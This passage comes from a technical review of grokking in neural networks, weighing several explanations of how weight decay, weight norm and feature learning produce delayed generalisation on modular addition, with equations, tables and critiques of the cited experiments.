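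Lasting mixtures would be a problem for the calculation above. With two or more factors, one circuit should end up with the whole logit, and the transformer multiplies more than two matrices. Yet when Varma and colleagues examined the ungrokking runs at convergence, the ratio between the two circuits' logits changed smoothly with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. The calculation assumes that the circuits have separate weights and give identical logits on every training example, and either assumption could be wrong. A generalising circuit might, for instance, leave some examples with small margins, and memorising just those could then be worth its cost. (If some training labels are wrong, a network that fits them has to keep some memorisation in any case.)

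The starting point also matters. A network trained from scratch needed around 2,000 examples to reach a test accuracy of about 70%, but one that had previously generalised needed only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept". The gap is roughly what one would expect if whichever circuit is already large has an advantage, as in the toy case with D = 3.

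### Changing the amount of data and the prime

Nanda and colleagues varied the share of the P = 113 table used for training. With 30% to 50%, the networks memorised first and generalised later. With 60% or more, they generalised at once. With 10% or 20%, they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. The delay also required limited data in other tasks. A transformer that learned to add five-digit numbers showed no gap between training and test loss when it saw new examples at every step, but a gap appeared when it had only 700.

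The prime P sets the size of the table. With 30% of the pairs, P = 53 gives about 840 training examples, P = 113 about 3,830 and P = 401 about 48,000. For P = 53, networks never generalised at a decay setting of 1, but they did at 5. For P = 401, they generalised immediately at every setting tried, from 0.3 to 8. Nanda and colleagues explain both results by the amount of weight needed to memorise the examples, which is small for P = 53 and very large for P = 401.

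For this to work, the squared weight norm the rule needs must grow more slowly with P than the number of examples does. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports relevant measurements from a simpler network without attention. At P = 59, the weight norm at the moment of generalisation stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 while the share of training pairs rose from 30% to 65%. From P = 29 to P = 97, the norm rose from 42 to 67, roughly as P^0.38. The squared norm therefore grows as about P^0.76, while the number of pairs at a fixed share grows as P². The norm the rule needs grows with P but is nearly constant in the amount of data at a given P. These measurements are only a rough guide to that norm, because the network may still have some memorising weights when it generalises.

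The result for P = 53 fits less well with the prediction that the critical size does not depend on decay. If the rule needs less weight than memorising 840 examples when decay is set to 5, it should also need less when decay is set to 1. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a small table needs stronger decay before the rule is favoured, which would contradict the prediction. The networks with a setting of 1 may instead have needed more time, since decay works five times more slowly at that setting. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

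Some networks certainly failed to generalise because training ended too soon. Nanda and colleagues' networks with 20% of the table had about 2,550 examples and did not generalise in 40,000 epochs, while some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised with fewer than 2,050, after millions of epochs. At P = 401, networks with 10% of the pairs memorised them and never generalised, although they had about 16,000 examples, four times as many as were enough at P = 113. If the trend in the norm continues to P = 401, the rule's squared norm should be only 2.6 times larger than at P = 113, so the weight the rule needs is unlikely to explain that failure.

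*When Data Falls Short* defines the critical data size as the smallest amount of data with which a network generalises at all, which depends on how long the network is trained. Varma and colleagues instead define it as the amount at which the memorising and generalising solutions need equally large weights. A network trained on more data than this can still fail to generalise in the time available.

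Larger sweeps have the same difficulty. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks without attention in 384 configurations, on 30% to 97% of the pairs and for up to 150,000 steps. Nearly all the networks with a decay setting of 1 or more generalised, but fewer than 60% did at a setting of 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorisation is stable below a critical decay strength of about 1. The networks that generalised at 0.1 are evidence against a strict threshold, and near the boundary, chance could decide whether a network generalised before the step limit.

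Among the networks that generalised, doubling the share of training data cut the time to generalise about fourfold, while doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of 1.2. More data also reduced the effect of decay. Under the first view, we would expect networks to generalise faster with more data, since more examples widen the gap between the weight needed to memorise and the weight needed to generalise. But this is a common finding, as *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) notes, and it could have other explanations.

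A related account emphasises speed rather than the amount of weight each solution needs. It predicts when grokking appears from the point where the time needed to memorise and the time needed to generalise cross. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested this with seven decay settings and six primes. Only 19 of the 42 combinations allowed a comparison of prediction with observation, and in those the crossing point predicted no better than the prime and the decay setting alone. This does little to weaken the first view, though 19 cases are few.

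### Can one tell the circuits apart?

The weakest part of the first view is its assumption that a network contains two circuits that can be identified and measured separately. Varma and colleagues could describe the generalising circuit, thanks to the rotation algorithm, but they write that they do not understand how the network memorises. They therefore attributed the part of the logits that consists of waves in a + b − c, at all 56 frequencies, to the generalising circuit and counted the rest as memorisation.

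The method can find a rule where there is none. Suppose a pure look-up table gives a logit of 1 to the right answer for 30% of the pairs and zero to everything else. Right answers are exactly those for which a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the table's average over all pairs has a peak there, and the waves reproduce that peak. The method would therefore attribute about 30% of the table's squared logits to a rule. On the pairs outside the table, it would report a rule that favours the right answer and a memorising circuit that opposes it by the same amount, although the table's logits there are all zero.

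Varma and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Both circuits favour the right answers on the training examples, so the measure tends to overstate the rule and understate memorisation. In semi-grokking runs it produced large negative logits for memorisation on the right training answers, which they also attribute to the overlap. The same problem affects their check on the networks meant to contain only the rule. The check required more than 95% of the logit norm to come from the same waves, and a look-up table for all the pairs would pass it. The rotation algorithm is still the more plausible reading for those networks, given Nanda and colleagues' analysis of the weights.

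Even taken at face value, the measurements do not show one circuit simply replacing the other. In a run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. From then until step 1,500, both circuits' logits rose while the total weight norm fell. Varma and colleagues suggest that training was removing weights that served neither circuit.

Their explanation also requires that no circuit be more efficient than the memorising one but less efficient than the generalising one. This may be roughly true for modular addition. But they explain the plateaus in semi-grokking runs by a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient than the last. With enough such circuits, it becomes hard to distinguish competition between two circuits from a network gradually finding ways to fit the same examples with smaller weights.

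## Second view: the network reduces its weight norm while keeping its fit

The second view describes this gradual process without dividing the network into circuits. A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in infinitely many ways. Training first reaches one of these fits, often one that generalises poorly. Weight decay then moves the network through other fits with progressively smaller weights, while the loss gradient corrects changes that would worsen the fit. Under squared loss, the weight settings that fit every training example exactly form the zero-loss set.

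### Learning to add from one sum

In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Tiberiu Musat illustrates the idea with a model that has only two weights. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this example, so the zero-loss set is a straight line. Only the weights (1, 1) give the right sum for every pair of numbers.

Training starts from (−1, 1) and minimises

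$$(w_1+w_2-2)^2+\lambda\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the sum s = w₁ + w₂ and the difference d = w₂ − w₁ follow separate equations:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=8-(4+2\lambda)\,s,\qquad \frac{dd}{dt}=-2\lambda\,d$$

The sum starts at 0 and approaches 4/(2 + λ), just under 2, at rate 4 + 2λ. The difference starts at 2. It doesn't affect the fit to the training example, so only weight decay changes it, shrinking it at rate 2λ. (The rate is 2λ rather than λ because this penalty lacks the usual factor of ½.) With λ = 0.01, the two rates are 4.02 and 0.02, so the second stage is about 200 times slower than the first.

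| Time | Weights | Training loss | Squared norm | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | (0.00, 1.96) | 0.002 | 3.83 | 1.92 |
| 10 | (0.18, 1.81) | 0.0001 | 3.32 | 1.34 |
| 50 | (0.63, 1.36) | 0.0001 | 2.25 | 0.27 |
| 200 | (0.98, 1.01) | 0.0001 | 1.98 | 0.0007 |

Test loss here is the average squared error when x₁ and x₂ come from a standard normal distribution. By time 1 the model fits its example with weights close to (0, 2), and test loss is still 1.92. The weights then move along the line towards (1, 1), and their squared norm falls from about 4 to 2.

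During this slide, w₁ grows from 0 to almost 1, although weight decay alone drives the change. At (0, 2), decay shrinks only w₂, which makes the output slightly too small. The loss gradient then raises both weights equally to restore the sum, so the net effect is a shift of weight from w₂ to w₁. Decay can therefore increase some weights while reducing the overall norm.

### From an informal picture to a theorem

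*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir) credits an informal version of this account to *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which compared training and test loss at different weight norms. Training loss was low at every norm above some value, giving an L-shaped curve, while test loss was low only in a middle range, giving a U-shaped curve. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its examples quickly, but it generalises only when weight decay has brought its norm down to the middle range. *Omnigrok* also reports grokking in image classification and sentiment analysis, produced with large starting weights, small datasets and weight decay.

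Lyu and colleagues (2023) then proved a two-stage result for homogeneous networks with very large starting weights and very weak decay. Early in training, such a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Much later, it approaches a point on the zero-loss set where no small move along the set would lower the norm to first order. The stages have different implicit biases, meaning they favour different solutions among the many that fit. Boursier and colleagues note that this result does not describe the slow drift between the stages. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, add that it does not prove grokking, because the end point need not have the lowest norm overall.

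Musat analyses the drift of a network that starts with zero loss and weights θ₀. Gradient flow never increases the sum of loss and penalty, which starts at λ‖θ₀‖², so the loss can never rise above this value. A small enough λ therefore keeps the network as close to the zero-loss set as one likes.

The next step concerns the direction of the loss gradient. Let J be the matrix that records how much each training output changes when each weight changes, and let r be the list of errors. The gradient of the squared loss is 2Jᵀr. A small move v along the zero-loss set leaves the training outputs unchanged, so Jv = 0, and the gradient is perpendicular to v:

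$$v^\top (2J^\top r) = 2\,(Jv)^\top r = 0$$

This is only approximately true slightly away from the set, because J varies from place to place. Musat proves that the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance from the set. The proof excludes singular points, such as places where two branches of the set cross. Almost all choices of target values produce a set without such points, but the targets of modular addition may be an exception.

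What remains is weight decay, which pulls the weights in the direction −θ. The loss cancels the part of this pull that would change the training outputs, and leaves

$$-(I-J^{+}J)\,\theta$$

where J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J. Of all directions along the zero-loss set, this is the one in which the norm falls fastest.

The two bounds do not fully prove this last step, because they allow the network to be a distance of order √λ from the set, where the loss could still move it along the set about as fast as decay does. The theorem of Boursier and colleagues rules this out for smooth losses. They speed up time by a factor of 1/λ, so that decay acts at a fixed rate and the loss gradient becomes very strong. They then track the point where the network would end up if decay were switched off. Only decay can move this point, because following the loss gradient alone leads the network to the same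 point. As λ goes to zero, the network and this point coincide, and both follow the steepest descent of the norm along the set.

The fitting time therefore hardly depends on λ, while the drift takes time of order 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) steps at learning rate η. The theorem covers only optimisation, not test loss. It guarantees only that the weights approach points where small changes that preserve the fit no longer reduce the norm to first order. These points may not be the fit with the smallest norm.

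### Does the drift produce general solutions?

Boursier and colleagues' clearest example is a table of numbers with missing entries. They generated a 20 × 20 table of rank 3, meaning it is the sum of three patterns, each a column multiplied by a row. They trained a product of two matrices, with room for ten patterns, on half of the entries, with λ = 0.001. The model soon fitted these entries using many strong patterns, but it predicted the hidden entries poorly. From around time 100, all but three patterns began to fade, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the whole table.

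The drift removes patterns here because the lowest squared norm that can produce a given table is twice the sum of the patterns' strengths (the table's singular values). This is the two-factor rule from the first view, under which a less efficient component can vanish completely. The drift replaces a fit spread over many patterns with one concentrated in three, although the model never contained a separate memorising circuit.

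Musat tested whether actual training on modular addition follows the predicted direction. He trained five two-layer networks with 128 hidden neurons on addition modulo 11, using squared loss and weight decay of 0.0001. He used seven of the 66 unordered pairs (misprinted as 77 in the paper) for testing. At each step he estimated the nearest zero-loss point by training briefly without decay, then calculated the direction that reduces the norm fastest there. He compared this direction with the actual change in the weights over ten steps, to average out oscillations across the zero-loss set. The two directions agreed most closely while test loss was improving.

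This supports the theory's description of the path, but seven test pairs say little about generalisation, and a network could follow the path without the path being what makes it generalise. Musat's second experiment is more informative on that point. He simulated only the first layer of a network for addition modulo 37, and at every step calculated the second layer that fits the training pairs exactly with the smallest weights. The first layer then follows the gradient of

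$$\|W_1\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(Y^\top (HH^\top)^{-1}Y\big)$$

where W₁ holds the first layer's weights, H the hidden neurons' outputs on the training pairs, and Y the target outputs. The second term is the squared norm that the second layer needs. It falls when the first layer supplies features from which the answers are easier to compute, so reducing the total norm can build features as well as shrink weights.

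Training loss was exactly zero throughout this simulation. In runs from five random starts, test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The number embeddings also formed circles, which make addition by rotation possible. Reducing the norm while keeping an exact fit is therefore enough to produce both delayed generalisation and circular embeddings in this setting. However, the simulated network has an advantage because its second layer is recalculated at every step, which does not happen in real training.

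### The same delay in linear models

A model that learns no features can show the same delay. Xu and colleagues studied ridge regression, which fits a linear model by squared loss plus a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. When there are more weights than examples, some directions in weight space have no effect on any training output. The random starting weights in those directions only shrink, by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, while training fits the other directions at a speed set by the data. Xu and colleagues proved that training loss becomes small early, while test loss stays high for a time proportional to 1/λ and eventually becomes small too.

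In their standard experiment, a model with 1,000 weights learns a linear function from 100 examples, with a learning rate of 1 and λ = 0.0001. Their bounds imply that training loss falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, and that test loss stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Test loss improves because decay erases the random starting weights, and the delay has little to do with learning the function. The inputs are so small that the correct outputs have a mean square of only 0.001, so a model that always outputs zero would have a test loss below 0.01.

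In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) separates the directions in weight space that affect test loss from those that do not. One of his linear models has 60 weights and eight training examples. Eight directions affect the training outputs, 12 affect only the outputs on unseen inputs, and the remaining 40 affect no outputs. Decay shrinks the last two groups at the same rate, but only shrinking the group of 12 changes test loss. Much of a fall in weight norm can therefore leave a model's outputs unchanged.

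Kim also showed that the delay depends on how one applies weight decay. With momentum, where each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one, a penalty inside the loss shrinks the unseen directions in about (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps, while decay applied separately from the loss takes about 1/(ηλ). At β = 0.95, separate decay is about 20 times slower, and his simulations matched this ratio.

Kim then tested the theory on a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 17 under squared loss. The network fitted its training pairs by step 400 and reached 90% test accuracy at about step 10,500. Among the runs that reached 90% in a grid of 27 settings, the time taken was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). Late in training, the test loss approached its final level at a rate within 25% of the prediction. However, the part of the weights that should have been responsible, identified at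 step 2,000, shrank several times more slowly. The directions that affect unseen pairs had changed by then, which suggests that the network was still learning features. The linear theory therefore predicts the timing well but not what changes inside the network. Kim used only one random start.

### Why the smallest weights need not generalise

As in the first view, whether a fit with small weights follows the general rule depends on how large a weight norm the rule needs. The geometry and the timing don't explain why it should.

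*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes a model in which memorising needs a smaller weight norm than generalising. Each input contains one useful feature, which is the correct label, +1 or −1, multiplied by a small number ε. The other features are random noise. The model multiplies the useful feature by two weights, u and v, and each noise feature by a single weight. With ε = 0.01, fitting the labels from the useful feature alone requires uv = 100, and the smallest squared norm that achieves this is 200, at u = v = 10. With 400 examples and 800 noise features, the noise correlates with the labels by chance, and the model can fit all 400 labels from noise alone with a squared norm of about 1.

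In this situation weight decay removes the rule and keeps the memorising solution. Gning and Dohmatob show that when noise features outnumber examples and both ε and decay are small, the model ends at chance (50%) test accuracy. With fewer noise features than examples, the model can no longer fit every label using noise alone, and it can learn the useful feature, though strong decay can still prevent this. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, the model reached 95% test accuracy under weaker decay but not at λ = 0.001.

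Similarly, Xu and colleagues' proof guarantees a low test loss only if the number of examples is large compared with the fourth power of the true solution's norm. They also warn that arbitrarily small weight decay may prevent generalisation altogether when the model cannot represent the true function exactly. The second view also depends on evidence that the rule needs only a small weight norm. For modular addition, Varma and colleagues' comparison of memorising and generalising networks provides that evidence independently.

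In Kim's linear model, test loss does not always fall steadily during the drift. If the smallest-norm fit is wrong on unseen inputs, test loss can drop below its final value and then rise as the weights keep shrinking.

To generalise, a transformer may need attention that gives enough weight to the relevant tokens, as well as a suitable weight norm. In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) analyse a one-layer transformer whose attention gives too little weight to a relevant token. Two inputs that differ only in that token then reach the later layers as nearly the same vector, and layers with small weights cannot turn such a small difference into different answers. They conclude that a suitable norm is necessary but not sufficient, and report networks with matched norms that failed to generalise. Their argument that the norm condition is necessary relies on earlier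 work.

### How far this applies to the standard experiments

The theorems assume squared loss, decay close to zero and gradient flow, whereas Nanda and colleagues used cross-entropy, a decay setting of 1 and AdamW. Under cross-entropy, no finite weights give zero loss. Boursier and colleagues also assume that the weights would stay bounded without decay, which is false under cross-entropy once a network classifies all its training examples correctly. A similar drift is plausible when the margins are large, but it does not follow from these theorems.

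The two stages also overlap more than the theory allows. It requires fitting to take much less time than 1/(ηλ), which is 1,000 steps at Nanda and colleagues' settings. Their memorisation phase lasted 1,400 steps, so decay was already reshaping the network during memorisation.

AdamW rescales the gradient for each weight, which changes where the weights settle. Suppose the single training example requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The loss gradient is twice as large for w₂ as for w₁, which makes it perpendicular to the zero-loss line. AdamW's rescaling removes this ratio, so each correction to the fit also moves the weights along the line. Gradient descent with a tiny penalty settles near (0.4, 0.8), where the squared norm is 0.80, the lowest on the line. If AdamW's corrections are equally large for both weights, the weights settle near (0.67, 0.67). The squared norm there is 0.89, but the largest weight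 is as small as it can be on the line, consistent with Xie and Li's theorem.

The norm can still fall a long way under AdamW. In the experiments of *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the squared norm was 7.5 to 28.5 times larger at memorisation than after generalisation. A fall this large fits the second view, but it does not show that the network took the steepest path to a lower norm.

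## Third view: weight decay also builds the general solution

In the second view's two-weight example, one weight grew from 0 to almost 1 because decay kept making the output slightly too small and the loss gradient kept correcting it. On the third view, this small error makes a network generalise by continuing to train the features the network uses to compute its answers. Lenz Pracher, Pascal de Jong and colleagues develop this idea into a quantitative theory in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*.

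### The error that weight decay leaves

The theory describes a network by its neural tangent kernel, a matrix K with one row and one column for each training output. The entry in row i and column j gives the effect on output i of changing the weights slightly in the direction that raises output j fastest. K equals JJᵀ, where J is the matrix from the second view. If K stayed constant, the network would learn like a linear model with fixed features, so a change in K means that the features are changing.

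Certain patterns of outputs, the eigenvectors of K, respond to training independently of one another. Each such direction has a kernel strength Λ, which is the rate at which gradient descent corrects an error in it. Weight decay pulls the same outputs towards zero. In a homogeneous network of degree D, decay of strength λ shrinks an output component f at the rate Dλf. If the target value is y, the component settles where the two rates are equal:

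$$\Lambda\,(y-f)=D\lambda f \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{y-f}{y}=\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda+D\lambda}$$

The last expression is the fraction of the target that remains as error. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, it takes these values:

| Kernel strength Λ | Target left as error | Time scale for settling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 4.5 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.002 | 91% | 45 |

The network therefore fits strong directions almost completely and leaves large errors in weak ones, which its current features represent poorly. Training accuracy can still be 100%, because an example counts as correct whenever the right answer has the largest output. Making λ ten times smaller reduces the error at Λ = 0.02 from 50% to 9%.

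(The λ in this formula is the optimiser's decay setting divided by a factor that depends on how the loss is averaged. In one of Pracher and colleagues' runs, the loss is an average over 230,472 output values, and a setting of 0.000025 corresponds to λ = 2.9.)

### How the error strengthens features

The calculation above holds the kernel fixed. To see why the kernel changes, take a model with two weights whose output is their product, f = uv. Its kernel is the single number Λ = u² + v², and gradient flow with weight decay gives

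$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=4f\,(y-f)-2\lambda\Lambda$$

While the output is positive but too small, training on the error increases the weights. Larger weights make the output easier to move, so Λ rises. Weight decay lowers Λ directly, but it also maintains the error that raises Λ.

Pracher and colleagues derive an equation of the same form for one direction in a network with a single hidden layer:

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}\approx a\,(y-f)-2\lambda\Lambda$$

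The coupling a measures how much correcting the error strengthens the kernel in the same direction. The authors assume that a is positive and roughly constant, but they point out that homogeneity does not guarantee that it is positive. In the two-weight model, a equals 4f, so it is negative whenever the output has the wrong sign.

With a constant positive a, the strength settles at

$$\Lambda_*=-\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+ay}$$

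For a = y = 1 and λ = 0.01, this is 0.99. For a direction with no target (y = 0), it is zero, so features that contribute nothing to the training answers disappear.

Once the error has settled to the fraction in the table, the growth equation becomes

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=2\lambda\left(\frac{ay}{\Lambda+2\lambda}-\Lambda\right)$$

Growth now takes a time of order 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) steps at learning rate η. With a = y = 1, a direction takes about 37 units of time to grow from 0.5 to 0.9 if λ = 0.01, and about 346 if λ = 0.001. Weaker decay therefore slows the growth, even though decay also weakens the kernel. Test accuracy can still jump, because a prediction becomes correct only when the output for the right answer exceeds the largest output for a wrong one, and many unseen pairs may reach that point at similar kernel strengths.

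The slow equation assumes that the error settles much faster than the kernel changes. This is reasonable for a direction that starts at 0.5, but not for the weak direction in the table that starts at 0.02 with an error of half its target. The slow equation predicts that this direction takes 45 units of time to reach 0.9, while the two original equations for error and kernel predict about 3. The large error quickly strengthens the kernel, which then shrinks the error. Under these equations, slow growth by a large factor is possible only in directions that the network already fits fairly well, so the largest leftover errors do not explain a long delay.

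The loss of directions without a target also doesn't explain why memorisation disappears. A stored answer to one training example has a target, since the right answer's output should be 1, and by the formula for Λ* it should survive. The theory may still favour the general solution, because a wave of one frequency matches every training answer at once. With n training examples and P possible answers, the wave's target is √(2n/P). This is about 7 for 2,376 examples at P = 97, compared with 1 for a single stored answer, and it rises with the amount of data. If the coupling were the same for both, the error would strengthen the wave more. But Pracher and colleagues report no measurements of the coupling, so this is only a possible explanation.

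### Watching and changing the kernel

To check whether features develop after fitting, Pracher and colleagues trained a network with 256 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They averaged the kernel's entries over examples with the same right answer, producing a 97 × 97 table of how strongly the answers share features. A periodic pattern in this table grew clearer between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. The table's leading eigenvectors also turned into waves. This is direct evidence that the features reorganise after the network has fitted its examples, though it comes from a single run. Because they rescaled the table to remove changes in overall strength, it does not show the growth in Λ that the theory describes.

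They also tested whether giving a network better features early shortens the delay. They trained 40 pairs of networks, each pair with the same starting weights and data. For the first 3,000 steps, one member of each pair received an extra penalty that pulled its table towards that of a network already trained on the task. Both members then trained identically up to step 30,000. On average, the unassisted networks first reached 50% test accuracy at step 20,200 and the assisted ones at about step 13,500.

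The result supports the claim that the state of the features determines much of the delay. It is weaker evidence that leftover error normally improves the features, because in this experiment the improvement came from a trained network. The experiment also had no third group trained towards an unrelated table, which would have shown whether any early disturbance speeds up generalisation.

### The learning-rate and decay grid

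The largest experiment is the 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and decay settings mentioned earlier, with 7,560 runs. Pracher and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer network on 368 of the 529 pairs for addition modulo 23, with the same random starting weights each time, and stopped after 24,000 steps. They sorted the runs into four outcomes, using 90% accuracy as the threshold:

| Outcome | Definition | Example: learning rate, decay setting |
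|---|---|---|
| No fitting | Training accuracy never passed 90% | 28.7, 0.00019 |
| Memorisation | Final training accuracy above 90%, test accuracy below | 0.87, 0.000033 |
| Grokking | Final training and test accuracy both above 90% | 2.36, 0.00012 |
| Forgetting | Training accuracy passed 90% but ended below it | 1.43, 0.0012 |

The definition of grokking does not require a delay, so it also covers a network that generalises while fitting its training examples. In the forgetting example, training accuracy reached 95% and then fell to 20% because weight decay was too strong for the network to keep fitting those examples.

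Networks memorised without grokking when the learning rate η times the weight decay setting λ was small. When decay was weak, the border with grokking lay near ηλ = 0.00011. At that value, a weight with no gradient would shrink to about 7% of its starting size over 24,000 steps. If the border followed a constant ηλ, doubling λ would halve the learning rate needed for grokking. The measured learning rate fell by slightly more than half, so the inverse relation was approximate even when decay was weak.

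In the runs that grokked, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). This threshold is very low for this data split. For 115 of the 161 test pairs, the training set contains the same two numbers in the opposite order, so a network could pass 10% by learning that order does not matter. The scaling may therefore partly describe how long networks take to learn this symmetry rather than the full rule.

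The theory also implies an upper limit on decay. If decay is so strong that Λ* lies below the strength needed for generalisation, longer training cannot help. Pracher and colleagues estimate this limit at 0.00070 and the limit for fitting the training examples at 0.00084. Just below the first limit, growth slows sharply, so the learning rate needed to generalise in 24,000 steps should rise. The fitted curve does turn upwards there. However, 0.00070 is also the largest decay setting the authors allowed into the fit, so the estimate may partly reflect that choice.

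The fitted values do not show that features grow. In the rescaled units of the fit, the kernel strength starts at 0.92818 and needs to reach 0.92849, an increase of 0.03%. The fit then multiplies the resulting time by about 25. Pracher and colleagues therefore treat the fitted values as effective quantities, useful for testing how the border depends on learning rate and decay but not for measuring the growth.

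A smaller grid of 1,890 one-block transformers, trained for up to 60,000 steps on the same data, showed the same broad pattern, even though the theory requires a homogeneous network and a transformer is not one. In the runs that generalised, the number of steps needed to reach 80% test accuracy, multiplied by ηλ, had a median of 0.92. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, ηλ was 0.001 and generalisation came after around 10,000 steps, so the product was about 10. The time scale may depend on 1/(ηλ) in both, but the constant varies widely with the network and the training method.

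### Decay sweeps under AdamW

Both grids used plain gradient descent with the penalty inside the loss. Nanda and colleagues had earlier varied weight decay under AdamW, using settings of 0.3, 1 and 3, and reported that weaker decay made networks generalise later. The epoch counts in their appendix show the opposite: about 3,000 for 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 for 1, and 20,000 for 3. The appendix has probably swapped the first and last counts, because they contradict both the sentence they appear in and the figure's caption. With that correction, the decay setting times the number of epochs would lie between 5,000 and 10,000 in all three cases, roughly as the inverse relation predicts.

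*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison. It reports transformers that learned modular addition and multiplication together, under AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. These are the average times to generalise on addition, over three random starts:

| Decay setting | Steps to 90% test accuracy | Decay setting × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,100 |
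| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,800 |
| 0 | never | – |

As weight decay increases from 0.1 to 0.5, the product varies by only about 20%, even though AdamW violates the theory's assumptions. Between 0.5 and 1.0, stronger decay helps much less.

Decay can also be too strong under other conditions. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports results for a network with about 12,000 weights, trained on 80% of the table for addition modulo 10. Without decay, 20% of runs generalised. The share rose to 27% with a weight decay of 0.01 and 90% with 0.1, then fell to zero with 1.0. This pattern fits the third view, but any account in which decay can outweigh the loss would also predict that generalisation fails when decay is too strong.

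Nanda and colleagues tested more directly whether decay helps to build the general solution by training a network without it. They conclude that the rotation circuit probably never formed, because excluded loss, the training loss after the key frequencies are deleted, did not rise as it should when a network comes to rely on the circuit. If decay only removed memorising components, the circuit should still have formed, with memorisation continuing to spoil the answers to unseen pairs. The result counts against that view, though they show only one such run.

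### Tian's three stages

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) presents a related theory of how individual neurons acquire their frequencies. It divides the training of a two-layer network under squared loss into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random features. Next, the hidden neurons learn features independently of one another. In the third stage, they begin to interact.

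The network needs leftover error to move out of the initial stage. While the hidden layer is still random, the output layer settles where the fraction of error left in each direction follows the formula above with D = 1, since only one layer is learning. When decay is weak, the gradient that reaches the hidden layer is then proportional to the decay strength. Tian therefore describes weight decay as the learning rate of feature learning.

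This gradient pushes each neuron to increase a quantity that measures how closely its outputs are related to the right answers. Tian proved that when the neurons square their input and the training set contains every pair, the local maxima of this quantity for addition modulo an odd number are waves of a single frequency. The number of training examples needed to keep these maxima grows roughly as P log P, much more slowly than the P² pairs in the table. With too few examples, the maxima can become memorising features. Once the neurons have learned some frequencies, the gradient concentrates on the missing ones.

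Tian compared networks with and without weight decay on addition modulo 71. The networks had 2,048 hidden neurons and were trained on 40% of the pairs, from 15 random starts. With decay set to 0.0002, the output weights changed first and the hidden weights later, and the networks generalised. Without decay, the gradient reaching the hidden layer was smaller and the networks did not generalise. The theory does not include the length of the transitions between stages, so it makes an inverse relation between decay and the delay before generalisation plausible but does not prove it.

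In this theory, a network memorises during grokking by fitting its output layer to random features, with no separate memorising circuit in the hidden layer. A new set of features replaces this solution, so weight decay does not have to remove memorising weights specifically.

### How far this differs from the second view

Linear models also have delays proportional to 1/(ηλ), so these delays do not show that leftover error builds features. According to *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), the two-stage theory of Lyu and colleagues gives a similar time, of order (log α)/λ, for networks whose starting weights have a very large scale α.

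When decay is weak compared with every kernel strength, the two views in fact describe the same motion. The leftover error is then approximately DλK⁻¹y. Its push on the weights is Jᵀ times this error. In a homogeneous network that nearly fits its targets, Jθ ≈ Dy, so the push becomes λJ⁺Jθ. Adding the pull of decay gives

$$\lambda J^{+}J\theta-\lambda\theta=-\lambda\,(I-J^{+}J)\,\theta$$

As in the second view, this is the direction along the zero-loss set in which the norm falls fastest. Weaker decay leaves a smaller error, but the pull that the error has to balance is also smaller. That is why Musat's simulation could build circular embeddings at exactly zero training loss, where recalculating the second layer at every step had the same effect as the leftover error.

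The third view goes beyond the second when weight decay is comparable to some kernel strengths and the network no longer stays close to an exact fit. Its predictions there rely on its least secure assumptions, that a single direction evolves largely independently of the others and that its coupling is positive and roughly constant. Pracher and colleagues also assume squared loss and a weight penalty added to the loss, so their equations do not directly cover Nanda and colleagues' run.

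Cross-entropy also weakens the link between weight decay and feature learning. Under squared loss, a network without decay can reach zero error, and its features then stop changing. The error never reaches zero under cross-entropy, so features could keep developing without decay. Tian likewise concludes that weight decay is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of feature learning, since anything that maintains a large enough gradient to the hidden layer can have the same effect.

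## Fourth view: shrinking weights are not what matters

The first three views all give weight decay an essential role. The simplest evidence for this is a run by Nanda and colleagues without weight decay, in which the network never generalised and its excluded loss never rose. On the fourth view, that network may have failed to generalise for another reason, since other networks generalise without weight decay or while their weight norm grows.

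The dispute involves three claims: that a network cannot generalise without weight decay, that decay makes it generalise sooner, and that decay erases memorisation in the networks trained with it. A network that generalises without decay refutes only the first. Power and colleagues had already reported such a network in 2022, trained on division, but their result did not explain why other networks without decay seem not to get past memorisation.

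### How training stalls

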